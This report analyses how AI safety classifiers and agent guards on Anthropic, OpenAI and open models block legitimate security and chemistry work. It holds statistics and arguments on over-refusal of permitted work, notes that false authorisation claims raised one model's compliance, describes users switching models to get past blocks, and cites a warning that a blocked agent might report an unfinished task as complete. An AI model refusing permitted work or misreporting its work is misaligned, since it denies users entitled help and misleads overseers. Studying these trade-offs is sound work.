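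The true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to about ten points, because each score has a standard error of between 1.6 and 2 points, which gives the difference a standard error of about 2.5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were about three points apart on the same benchmark, which suggests that the gap isn't due to chance, but the scores are too noisy to tell whether it grew.

If the gap is real, probably more than 5% of trials were interrupted, because some interrupted trials would have failed anyway and the fallback model may have completed others.

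### Guards that check single tool calls

Some classifiers, such as Claude Code's auto mode, protect the agent's user instead of looking for misuse by that user. Researchers have measured the false-positive rates of similar classifiers directly by testing them on harmless actions.

In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) built a guard on the assumption that an attacker has already taken over the agent. It checks each proposed action against fixed rules, then with two classifiers: a list of 37 suspicious patterns, and DeBERTa, a small language model that Fokou trained to recognise prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text). Uncertain cases go to a larger language model, and occasionally to a human.

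Fokou sent this guard 280 attacks and 50 harmless actions from normal development work, such as installing packages, writing files and sending email. The default configuration blocked 277 attacks and none of the harmless actions. A maximum-security configuration blocked all 280 attacks, but also 18 of the harmless actions (36%).

DeBERTa caused 14 of the 18 false positives. It was trained on about 16,000 text samples and was 98.8% accurate on further samples of the same kind. But action payloads are a different kind of input. A file-writing action consists of a path and the file's contents, and an email action has fields for the recipient, subject and body. The classifier has to label every input either safe or injection, even if it is unlike anything in the training data. Commands and structured fields presumably look more like injected instructions than like ordinary prose.

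DeBERTa gave these 14 harmless actions a confidence of 1.00, so raising the threshold from its usual 0.85 would not have let them through. Fokou's default configuration instead skips DeBERTa for seven types of action and sends those actions to the larger model.

The language model caused the remaining four false positives, on commands it couldn't interpret without knowing what the agent was doing. Fokou notes that these might not recur on another run. The mismatch between text and actions may affect misuse classifiers less if their training includes agent work. Anthropic, for instance, weighted the training data for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers towards long agent tasks.

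*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared several guards on two sets of scenarios, one of 300 and one of 630. In the table, a false positive is any verdict other than "allow" on a safe action. That includes warnings, which let the action run, so the rates overstate how often the guards would block safe actions. A miss is a dangerous action that the guard allows, with or without a warning.

| Guard | False positives (300 scenarios) | Misses (300 scenarios) | False positives (630 scenarios) | Misses (630 scenarios) |
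|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 0.0% | 88.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 2.3% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, as judge | 7.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 as second opinion | 9.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 96.2% | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.0% |

Adding a language model to AgentTrust's rules sharply reduced missed attacks but increased false positives roughly two- to fourfold. The model, DeepSeek-V3, flagged routine operations such as copying files to a staging server because it lacked information about which server was which. Yang concludes that the version with the model suits production systems, where a missed attack has serious consequences, and that the rules alone suit everyday programming.

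NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit for controlling chatbots, flagged even routine commands such as "git status". Yang attributes this to the toolkit's design for chat, where a mistaken refusal does little harm. The design can't fully explain the result, because Yang ran the toolkit with a custom prompt on DeepSeek-V3, and that model flagged only 7.5% of safe actions when used directly. The prompt, or the way Yang adapted the toolkit, may account for much of the difference.

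Both sets of results are biased in the guards' favor, because Fokou and Yang each built the guard, wrote the test cases, and added rules after early tests exposed gaps. The samples of harmless actions are small. Zero blocks out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, and AgentTrust's 2.1% on the larger collection is four mistakes on 188 safe operations.

The harmless actions in these tests come from ordinary software development. A penetration tester's commands would be blocked much more often, since Fokou's pattern list includes reverse shells, which give remote control of a machine, and attempts to gain administrator rights. A guard with no false positives on Fokou's 50 actions could still block much of an authorised penetration test.

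### Newer figures and what they leave out

In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model refused 0% of benign requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic ran this test without the production classifiers, so the figures cover only refusals by the model itself. Fable 5 refused 0.01% and 0.59% on the same test, although its classifiers had blocked every high-school biology question in the June probe.

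Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked more defensive security work than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The card shows these results in charts but gives no percentages in the text.

The published figures for Fable 5.2, released in November, are relative to Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 55% overall in early testing on claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products. Pogorelec also reports drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If nearly all blocks fell into those two fields, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity to produce the 55% average, although rounding makes this a loose estimate.

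The share of sessions still blocked after a 55% cut depends on the starting rate. The cut would leave 1.8% of sessions blocked if Fable 5.1 blocked 4% before it, but 0.18% if it blocked 0.4%. The under-5% figure can't serve as the starting rate because it describes Fable 5 at launch, before Anthropic changed both the biology and the cybersecurity classifiers.

None of these figures gives the share of sessions blocked among working penetration testers, incident responders or chemists. They also don't separate classifier errors from margin blocks and policy blocks in live traffic, or estimate how much of that traffic was malicious. Anthropic could estimate the share for these professionals by counting how often its classifiers blocked customers in its verification programmes before they were approved. The live-traffic rates above are all for Anthropic's models and can't be applied to OpenAI's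 GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4, which run under different rules and thresholds.

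## Penetration testing, vulnerability research and incident response

An authorised penetration test has five main stages, and safeguards interfere with some much more than others. The tester maps the client's systems (reconnaissance), looks for a flaw, proves that an attacker could exploit it, uses it to move further into the network, and reports the findings. The table applies Anthropic's published rules for its Fable models to each stage. The last column is an inference from those rules.

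| Stage | What the agent might do | Treatment on Fable models | Likely kind of block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | List the client's public servers and their software versions | Low-risk, but often blocked | Margin block |
| Finding a flaw | Search the client's code | Source code allowed since Fable 5.1; binaries blocked | Classifier error or margin block for source code; policy block for binaries |
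| Proving it | Write and run an exploit | Blocked | Policy block |
| Moving further | Use one compromised machine to reach another | Blocked | Policy block |
| Reporting | Describe the flaw and recommend a fix | Presumably allowed | Classifier error or margin block |

Anthropic's rules for its Opus and Sonnet models are narrower, and in July 2026 it listed only prohibited uses and high-risk dual uses as blocked on them. Opus should therefore allow a scan of public servers that Fable 5 blocks, so falling back to Opus can let a tester continue reconnaissance. Fallback helps much less when the tester needs an exploit, because Opus blocks those too.

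Many testers have only the address of a running website, without source code or a binary. To look for flaws, they have to send the site hostile input, which probably counts as penetration testing under Anthropic's rules. Policy blocks would therefore begin at the second stage for these testers.

The rules are stricter for the later stages of a penetration test. A red team often directs the machines it has compromised from a central server, which is called command and control. In September 2026 Anthropic told a newly approved customer that command-and-control infrastructure and mass data exfiltration were still prohibited. Anthropic may have relaxed this in October, when it listed offensive tool development among the activities allowed for approved red teams and left command and control out of its examples of prohibited activity.

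By the time an agent writes a penetration test report, its context is full of exploit code and stolen test data. A classifier that judges output together with the earlier conversation could therefore block the report, even though writing it adds nothing to an attack.

### Bounties, patches and malware

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its products. Hunters go through the same early stages as penetration testers and usually have to show that a flaw is real before they are paid, which is the step where the block on exploits applies. Individual hunters can get verified for validating vulnerabilities, but only organisations can get verified for exploit development.

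Engineers patching their own product should be blocked least often. Anthropic states that nobody needs verification to review code, patch known issues or triage security alerts on its generally available models. But a careful engineer also wants to reproduce the flaw before fixing it and attack the patched version afterwards. Both steps involve something close to an exploit, and Anthropic also lists exploit validation as work that Claude may block. An agent that does the whole job in one session therefore moves between allowed and restricted work.

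Incident responders have a similar problem. They read logs, work out how the intruder got in, analyse any malware left behind and then secure the system. Reconstructing the intruder's exploit can look identical to an attack, although log analysis does not resemble one. Malware is usually compiled, so analysing it can also trigger Fable 5.1's block on searching binaries for vulnerabilities.

### Complaints from users in 2026

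In early April, exploit researchers found that Claude Code was rejecting tasks it had accepted days earlier. PiunikaWeb linked this to new cybersecurity protections that Anthropic was rolling out. Blocks on exploit development were policy blocks, since Anthropic had decided to stop such work on unapproved accounts. Claude Code also rejected follow-up messages, and if a message was harmless and only the earlier conversation was suspicious, the block was an error or a margin block. The article also reports that a developer known as Theo got an error when he asked Claude Code to analyse its own source code, which was probably a mistake as well.

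A second group of complaints followed the release of Claude Opus 4.7. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* cites The Register's count of over 30 GitHub reports in April 2026 about Claude Code flagging apparently harmless content as a policy violation. Such reports had been rising sharply since October 2025. The count can't be turned into a rate, because most blocked users never file a report and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many sessions ran without trouble.

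The examples are more useful than the count. Claude refused prompts in Russian, which can be a classifier error only if the prompts were harmless. It flagged teaching material for a cybersecurity lab, which could be any of the three kinds, since students write exploits in some lab exercises. It also failed to recognise approved exemptions when users connected through the API. The fault could be in how Anthropic's systems look up approvals rather than in the classifier, or the users may have been working from an organisation the approval didn't cover.

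Two threads on the forum of Cursor, a code editor, describe blocks on ordinary programming. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a user got policy errors on requests to change a flag from true to false or to write "Hello, world!". The errors became more frequent as the user repeated the same prompt. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, a user who had worked on an internal project for weeks with Opus 4.6 got the error on every action after moving to the new model, and couldn't switch back. These look like the clearest classifier errors of the year, but Cursor sends the model its own instructions and parts of the user's project with each message, so the user may never have seen the text that triggered the block.

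In February, OpenAI had acknowledged a similar problem in its notes on Codex, warning that its monitors might occasionally flag legitimate work or work unrelated to security. It asked users to report mistaken rerouting with a feedback command. It expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number. Rerouting a request unrelated to security is a classifier error, but because OpenAI's early checks applied largely to whole accounts, other work on the same account could have caused the rerouting.

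The notices make diagnosis harder. In June, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, blocked users saw a notice that Fable 5 had flagged their message "for cybersecurity or biology topics", so they couldn't tell which of the two classifiers had fired.

In November, a senior product engineer described a blocked patch in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). The engineer had asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it before it could finish. Anthropic intends to allow such patches, so this was an error or a margin block, unless the agent had begun to test the flaw by exploiting it. The engineer eventually used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which demonstrated the flaw, helped fix it and checked the result.

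The same post mentions earlier blocks on a different task. When someone publishes an exploit for software the engineer uses, the engineer wants to know whether an attacker could adapt it to the company's services. Testing this amounts to exploit development, so those were probably policy blocks, even though the purpose was just as defensive.

Some complaints about blocked security work may not involve a classifier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reported in November that users of Opus 5.5 were having reverse engineering tasks blocked. An Anthropic employee confirmed only that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt to discourage copying other people's games. That change concerns intellectual property and works through the model's instructions, not a classifier. Some of the blocks might come from this change and others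 from the cybersecurity classifier.

### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

Complaints can't show how often defenders are refused, because they leave out everyone who got an answer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed a complete set of requests, made up of 2,390 single-message conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. The study looked for refusals in the text of the models' replies, so it measured the models' own behaviour rather than that of separate classifiers.

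Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusals were more common when a prompt contained one of eleven terms associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". They were also more common when the student claimed authorisation, for instance by writing "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side).

| Feature of the prompt | Refusal rate with it | Refusal rate without it |
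|---|---|---|
| Attack-related term | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Claim of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claim of authorisation, among prompts with an attack-related term | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why a claim of authorisation might make a model more likely to refuse. The claim may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often make such claims falsely. To test the effect, they had a language model rewrite prompts to remove the claim but keep the technical content. The refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

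This is weaker evidence than it looks. The description suggests that they rewrote only the prompts that models had refused, in which case the refusal rate could only go down. A model whose answers vary would accept some of those prompts on a second try even if they were unchanged. In the one example they print, the rewrite also changed more than the claim. A student wanted a program that tries default passwords on every web application in a network "to train our cyber athletes", and the new version gave the purpose as improving "our skills".

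The 50% figure also rests on very few cases. The published percentages imply that about 120 conversations contained an attack-related term and that only about ten of those also claimed authorisation. The broader comparison, with roughly 130 claims of authorisation, is more reliable. But students may have been more likely to mention their authorisation when they expected trouble, so the requests that mentioned it may have been riskier.

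The models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (tightening a system's settings), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and none for log analysis.

The study's method of counting refusals probably inflates some of these rates. A script marked a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about malware might easily contain either. When three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand, they marked 35% as refusals, while the script marked 50%. Judging by their agreement figures, about a third of the replies the script marked were not refusals. The script also missed a few real refusals, so the overall rate of 12.2% could still be about right, but the ranking of tasks is less certain.

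Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals from the prompts. A predictor that used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only the listed terms and claims of authorisation scored 0.572. They conclude that the models respond to a prompt's resemblance to harmful requests rather than to single words. This is plausible, but only about 5% of the prompts contained a listed term, so a predictor built on those terms had little chance of doing well.

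### Analysis, proof of concept and exploit

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested current models in November with their providers' safeguards switched on. Of the 5,614 refusals recorded for closed models, 99.5% came from the provider's filters or from fallback to another model. These results are therefore direct evidence about classifiers, unlike the competition study's.

The benchmark takes 430 known vulnerabilities in real software and hacking challenges and turns each into three separate requests:

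- **Analysis.** The agent gets the source code without a description of the flaw and has to find and explain one.
- **Proof of concept.** The agent gets the code and the description and has to show that the flaw is real with as little as possible, such as an input that crashes the program.
- **Exploit.** The agent has to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running its own commands on the server or reading secret data.

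Each request starts in a fresh session on an isolated network. Saebo and colleagues count every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. Because proofs of concept vary in risk, three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that need less work to become a real attack. Crashing the text editor Notepad++ with an overlong folder name rates 1, because an attacker would still need major new research to gain control. Injecting a command into a web server rates 4, because the attacker only has to swap in a different command. For the main results, the researchers count proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

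The researchers checked the ratings by giving two open-weight models a working proof of concept and asking for an exploit. At level 4, this raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 and the other's from 21 to 26. At level 1, neither model produced an exploit even with the proof of concept. The scale therefore seems to track how much a proof of concept helps an attacker, although the experts placed a task on the same side of the safe line in only 82% of paired comparisons.

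| Models | Safe proofs of concept refused | Risky proofs of concept refused | Risky requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Almost none | Almost none | 59–64% |

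The last column covers only the requests whose results Saebo and colleagues could check automatically. They tested no Google model.

The five strictest models refused requests for proofs of concept regardless of how dangerous the particular proof was, but they differed greatly on requests for analysis. GPT-6 Astra refused only 5 of the 430 analysis requests. Opus 5.5 answered 37.6% of all safe requests, which works out to about half of the analysis requests and none of the proofs of concept.

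Anthropic allows its general models to review code, and other available models could find the flaws in this test. The about 209 refused analyses on Opus 5.5 were therefore classifier errors or margin blocks. The refused proofs of concept are more likely to be policy blocks, because Anthropic warns that exploit validation may need verification. An authorised tester would also count the blocked exploits as false positives, but the benchmark scores them as correct refusals.

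Opus 4.8 refused the safe proofs of concept more often than the risky ones. One possible reason is that many tasks rated low-risk involve memory errors in compiled software, which look technical and alarming, while many rated high-risk are short web attacks. A Fable user who needs a harmless crash demonstration will probably be refused again when the request falls back to Opus 4.8.

Older systems also tended to stop later. Opus 4.8 averaged about 247,000 tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) before a refusal, whereas GPT-6 Astra refused immediately in 863 of 865 cases. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files before the block. Late blocks waste more of a legitimate user's work and may come after an attacker already has the useful part.

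Saebo and colleagues also tested whether models respond differently when users say who they are. On 50 of the tasks, they added an introduction in which the user claimed to be a student, a defender, a penetration tester with written authorisation or a benchmark researcher. Opus 5.5 answered 53.4% of the safe requests without an introduction and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one, so a truthful tester gained nothing by mentioning the authorisation. GPT-5.6 Terra answered more of the risky requests when given an introduction, which a user could exploit by lying. Three other models barely changed. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

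Another test on the same 50 tasks is relevant to the complaint that earlier material in a session leads to later refusals. GPT-5.6 Terra refused about as often when it kept its context from analysis through to exploit (41 refusals) as it did in fresh sessions (44). The test covered only one lenient OpenAI model, so it doesn't contradict what researchers reported about Claude Code.

### What a block costs a defender

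Most defenders should face no disruption, because classifiers are meant to allow most secure coding and patching. GPT-6 Astra's results on analysis show that a provider can come close to this while still blocking every exploit. Opus 5.5's results are much worse, but they probably overstate how often everyday code review is blocked, because the benchmark uses direct requests to find vulnerabilities in code known to contain them.

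There is little evidence on how much being blocked hinders people's work. Campbell and colleagues describe a comparison between each student team's refusal rate and its competition score but report no result, so the figures below are rough estimates.

Rephrasing a message or retrying on another model probably takes a few minutes. Restarting a session might take 15 minutes to an hour, since the agent has to read the code and repeat its tests. The wasted computation costs little by comparison. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* lists Fable 5's launch prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so 247,000 tokens would cost between about $2.50 and $12.

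Anthropic aims to decide on requests for defensive access within two days and for red-team access within two weeks, but in October it said that red-team reviews were running late. A penetration tester with a two-week contract could lose the whole engagement waiting for approval, or more likely would do the work with other tools.

The cost of leaving a flaw open depends mostly on whether anyone is attacking it. Suppose a successful attack would cost a company $1 million. If the chance of a successful attack is 1% a month, a two-day delay costs about $670 on average. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and have a 10% chance of success each day, the same delay costs about $190,000. The product engineer in November was probably closer to the first case, and could have typed the one-line fix by hand. An incident responder is in the second case, as Hugging Face was when closed models refused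 to help it respond to an intrusion in July.

A short delay can become a long one when an agent runs unattended. Campbell and colleagues warn that a blocked agent might report the task as complete while the flaw is still open, and it would stay open until somebody checked.

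## Chemistry and biology research

Anthropic intends its classifiers to allow most defensive programming, but it makes no such allowance for professional drug research. It still routes a large fraction of its Fable models' requests in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design to a weaker model, and it recommends against using Fable models for professional biology. Most of the blocks a medicinal chemist encounters therefore result from Anthropic's policy rather than classifier errors.

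### Why one classifier covers both fields

Anthropic assesses chemical and biological weapons together. A model has what the company calls CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons of either type. It has CB-2 capabilities, which concern new weapons, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

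Chemistry and biology also overlap in the laboratory. A toxin is a chemical that an organism makes, and drug designers work with both small molecules and proteins. A chemist who builds on the API may not recognise that a refusal concerns chemistry, because Anthropic labels these refusals "bio" and has no separate category for chemistry.

Anthropic uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to show how closely developing a medicine can resemble developing a poison. Scientists developed it by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Someone starting such a project would ask which components have the strongest effect and how to isolate them, and a poisoner could ask the same questions. Live vaccines raise a similar problem because their makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

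Three routine tasks in drug research are dual-use. In toxicology, a program scores candidate molecules by how harmful they are likely to be. The calculation is the same whether a drug company uses it to discard the most harmful molecules or a weapons maker uses it to find them. In synthesis planning, a chemist works backwards from a molecule to ingredients that suppliers sell, and the method doesn't depend on what the molecule does to a person. In molecular design, a chemist looks for structures that bind to a chosen protein in the body. Depending on the protein and the dose, such a structure could treat a disease or stop someone's breathing.

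Expert chemists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic found this overlap in practice. They rated the model's help with chemical weapons at or near specialist level in a few areas. Two of these are ordinary work for a medicinal chemist: choosing among candidate molecules while balancing several properties, and following standard synthesis procedures while correcting known failures. The model also helped with acquiring materials and keeping the operation secret, which few chemists need. Questions about these would be a better warning sign, but a careful attacker could keep them out of the session.

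### The launch decision of June 2026

Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it kept them and added a much broader classifier that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic was "no longer certain" that blocking the narrow set was enough. It worried that well-resourced attackers would seek help with risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

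In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without training for the task, although shell assembly is the simplest trait of this kind to predict.

In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates planned a novel chemical agent with the model's help, and three others used only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model helped significantly compared with the internet alone, but that its overall benefit was moderate. The plans were plausible on paper, but the model made arithmetic errors, could not reliably write molecules in standard notation, and left problems of physics and scale unsolved. The trial is weak evidence about what an attacker could build, because the control group had only three people and the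 only results were written plans.

The result that came closest to CB-2 was from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a strategy. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, and graders estimated that such plans would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that reading, since generalists would take both top places one time in five if the two kinds of team were equally good, but six teams are too few to rule out that specialists kept some advantage.

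Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. So it restricted the model because of a danger it couldn't rule out. The concern about new weapons probably also explains why the restriction was so broad. A classifier can learn the names and production steps of known agents, but research towards an unknown one may look like any other project.

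Anthropic said that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's release by "weeks or months". It announced a narrower classifier 59 days after launch, which fits that estimate. In the meantime, the broad classifier flagged a lot of schoolwork, including every high-school biology question in the June probe described earlier.

### The August revision

Anthropic revised the classifier in five steps:

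1. It rewrote the classifier's constitution and described benign uses in detail.
2. It asked a range of experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. It produced new training data from the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier on that data.
5. It checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research while letting more benign requests through.

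In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The reduction came partly from a narrower safety margin and partly from a classifier that better distinguished benign questions from dual-use ones, but the 85% figure doesn't separate the two effects.

The figure also counts fallbacks from all users, most of whom are not scientists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 850 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks at launch came from health and homework questions and 150 from professional research. A revision that ended fallbacks for all the health and homework questions but none of the research would cut fallbacks by 85% without helping any researchers. The true split is unknown, but Anthropic's description of the update suggests a similar pattern. Anthropic promised far fewer fallbacks for people interpreting lab results, asking about symptoms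 or studying biology, and more support for healthcare professionals on clinical tasks. The figure does not measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses.

Virology, toxicology, molecular design, protein design and drug development stayed blocked. Fable 5.2 reduced biology blocks further in November, but Anthropic still lists dual-use biology among the requests that trigger a fallback on that model.

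According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 also has classifiers similar to Fable 5's and falls back to Opus 5, which has only the narrower biology safeguards of Opus 4.8. A chemist who upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may therefore run into new blocks.

### A drug project with many steps

Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 helps a medicinal chemist improve a drug candidate. The last column of this table is an inference from Anthropic's list of restricted topics.

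| Step | What the agent does | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Summarises what is known about the disease | Allowed if the material is general |
| Design | Proposes variants of the molecule | Falls back as drug design |
| Toxicity | Predicts which variants would damage the liver | Falls back as toxicology |
| Synthesis | Plans how to make the best variant | Probably falls back as drug development |
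| Analysis | Checks the identity and purity of the product | Uncertain, since earlier steps are still in the context |

A fallback normally lasts about an hour, so after one at the design step, Opus 5 would probably do the rest of the work, including the analysis, even if Fable's classifier would not have flagged it. If the chemist's software receives each response in one piece instead of as a stream, Opus 5 also has to start the interrupted step without the partial answer. If Opus 5 is overloaded, Anthropic returns the original refusal, which leaves the step undone.

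Splitting the work among subagents can limit the effect of a false positive. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells automated code review, quotes Anthropic's guidance that only the subagent that receives a refusal switches to a fallback model, while the rest of the session continues on Fable. The chemist could give the toxicity predictions to one subagent. But the results eventually return to the main agent, and the classifier checks everything the main agent reads.

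Mixing models can also distort the results. If the classifier flags only some molecules, Fable scores the ones that look harmless and Opus 5, the weaker model, scores the ones that look dangerous. The chemist then compares scores from two models, with the weaker model's scores covering the molecules for which accurate toxicity predictions matter most. The API records which model answered each request, so a team that checks can find these cases and rerun all the molecules on one model.

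Fallback does much less harm to routine analysis. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 5 received a laboratory's raw files for one sample. One file came from nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how the hydrogen atoms in a molecule are arranged, and the other from a technique that separates a sample and measures the mass of its parts. Opus 5 processed them in 23 and 19 minutes and calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. Anthropic estimates that a chemist usually needs half an hour to an hour for this analysis.

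Chemists also pay for blocked requests. Anthropic charges for a biology refusal even when the model has produced no output, but not for a cybersecurity refusal at the same stage. The charge is meant to make large-scale attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and Anthropic chose to apply it in categories where it measures few false positives. At Fable 5's launch price, a refusal late in an agent's job, with 200,000 tokens of context, would cost about $2 before any discount for cached text, and the fallback answer costs extra. If Anthropic counts only unintended blocks as false positives, its measured rate excludes the intended blocks on drug design, so a low rate does not show that drug researchers are rarely blocked.

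### A greeting that set off the classifier

In *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Claburn (2026) quotes a bug report from the launch week by Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. Famulare reported that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 at the very start of almost every session. In one session, Famulare had typed only "hello!", and the agent had not opened any files or called any tools.

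Famulare suspected that the cause was the material Claude Code sends with every message, such as its instructions and the names of connected tools. One tool's name began with "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease", and Hyrax notes that a biology classifier could classify this as epidemiology. The explanation is plausible, since Anthropic's classifiers check the whole context, but it is Famulare's own. Disconnecting the tools and resending the same greeting would be a simple test. If Famulare was right, these were classifier errors that would recur in every session until the classifier or the tool names changed.

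Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer". Another user asked Anthropic to allow use of the model for laboratory management systems that do no research. Reece (2026) quotes the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who objected that the filters often blocked "even medical questions". All these complaints date from June, and the August revision was meant to resolve many of them.

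First-hand accounts from working chemists are much harder to find. The notice users saw in June mentioned "cybersecurity or biology" but not chemistry, so some chemists may have reported their blocks as biology problems. Others may have stayed on Opus, where only the narrower safeguards applied. The lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that chemists had little trouble.

### OpenAI and Google

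OpenAI also restricts dual-use life-science work by default. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes the company's approach as conservative and acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have a service agreement with it, after checks that include their biosafety and security controls. A chemist at a small company without such an agreement would have to work within the standard safeguards. OpenAI's description doesn't quantify the friction, so readers can't compare it with the fallback rates on Anthropic's models.

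Google does not appear to have published a comparable account of how the safeguards on Gemini 4 treat chemistry and life-science requests.

### Rare catastrophes and delayed medicines

Anthropic accepted a high number of false positives because misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic and because skilled attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The argument for broad blocking is that if an attack could kill a million people, even a tiny reduction in its probability justifies a lot of inconvenience.

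Its value depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose the broad classifier lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by one in 100,000, which saves ten lives a year on average. If it also delays by one month a medicine that would save 1,000 lives a year, about 83 people die because of the delay, and the blocking does more harm than good. If the classifier instead lowers the chance by one in 1,000, it saves 1,000 lives a year and clearly does more good than harm. Both reductions are invented, and no published evidence shows which is more realistic.

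thezvi defends the launch on different grounds. Users who disliked the fallbacks were comparing Fable 5 with an unrestricted model that Anthropic would never have released to everyone. The realistic alternative was Opus for every request, so a user whom the safeguards sent back to Opus 5% of the time was still better off. This is a good reply to most customers. Biologists gained almost nothing from the launch, but they lost nothing either, since Opus 4.8 remained available. The argument gets weaker with time, however, because it assumes that Anthropic has no better classifier or access scheme to offer.

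Anthropic's argument about state weapons programmes is less convincing. It cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment as evidence that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes, which a frontier model could accelerate. But in the launch system card, Anthropic estimated that a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker would have a significant chance of getting at the unrestricted model, for example by stealing its weights. A classifier can't stop someone who has stolen the model. It is more useful against groups that have money and scientists but can't break into an AI company.

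Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that nobody can yet reliably predict what a biological design will do, so new threats will get past filters that look for dangerous content. They would rather verify users than inspect content, starting with research institutions that vouch for their scientists. Their objection is strongest against narrow filters, which have to recognise dangerous designs. A classifier that blocks all molecular design doesn't need to predict what any molecule does, but it also blocks everyone who designs medicines. Verification would let most of these people work, although it would do little to stop a malicious scientist at a trusted institution.

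Broad blocking can also hinder people who study the danger. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below their predecessors on tests of risky biological skills because their safeguards block the tasks. Capability is still rising overall, but a reader who saw only those models' scores could underestimate what they can do without safeguards.

The possible loss to medicine from false positives is large if models speed up research. Anthropic's protein designers accelerated parts of their work about tenfold with Mythos 5, and they found strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted. But designing a molecule is only an early part of making a drug. If design takes six months of a ten-year project, doing it ten times faster saves a little over five months, or less than 5% of the total. Anthropic also notes that many obstacles to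 faster drug development involve policy and operations.

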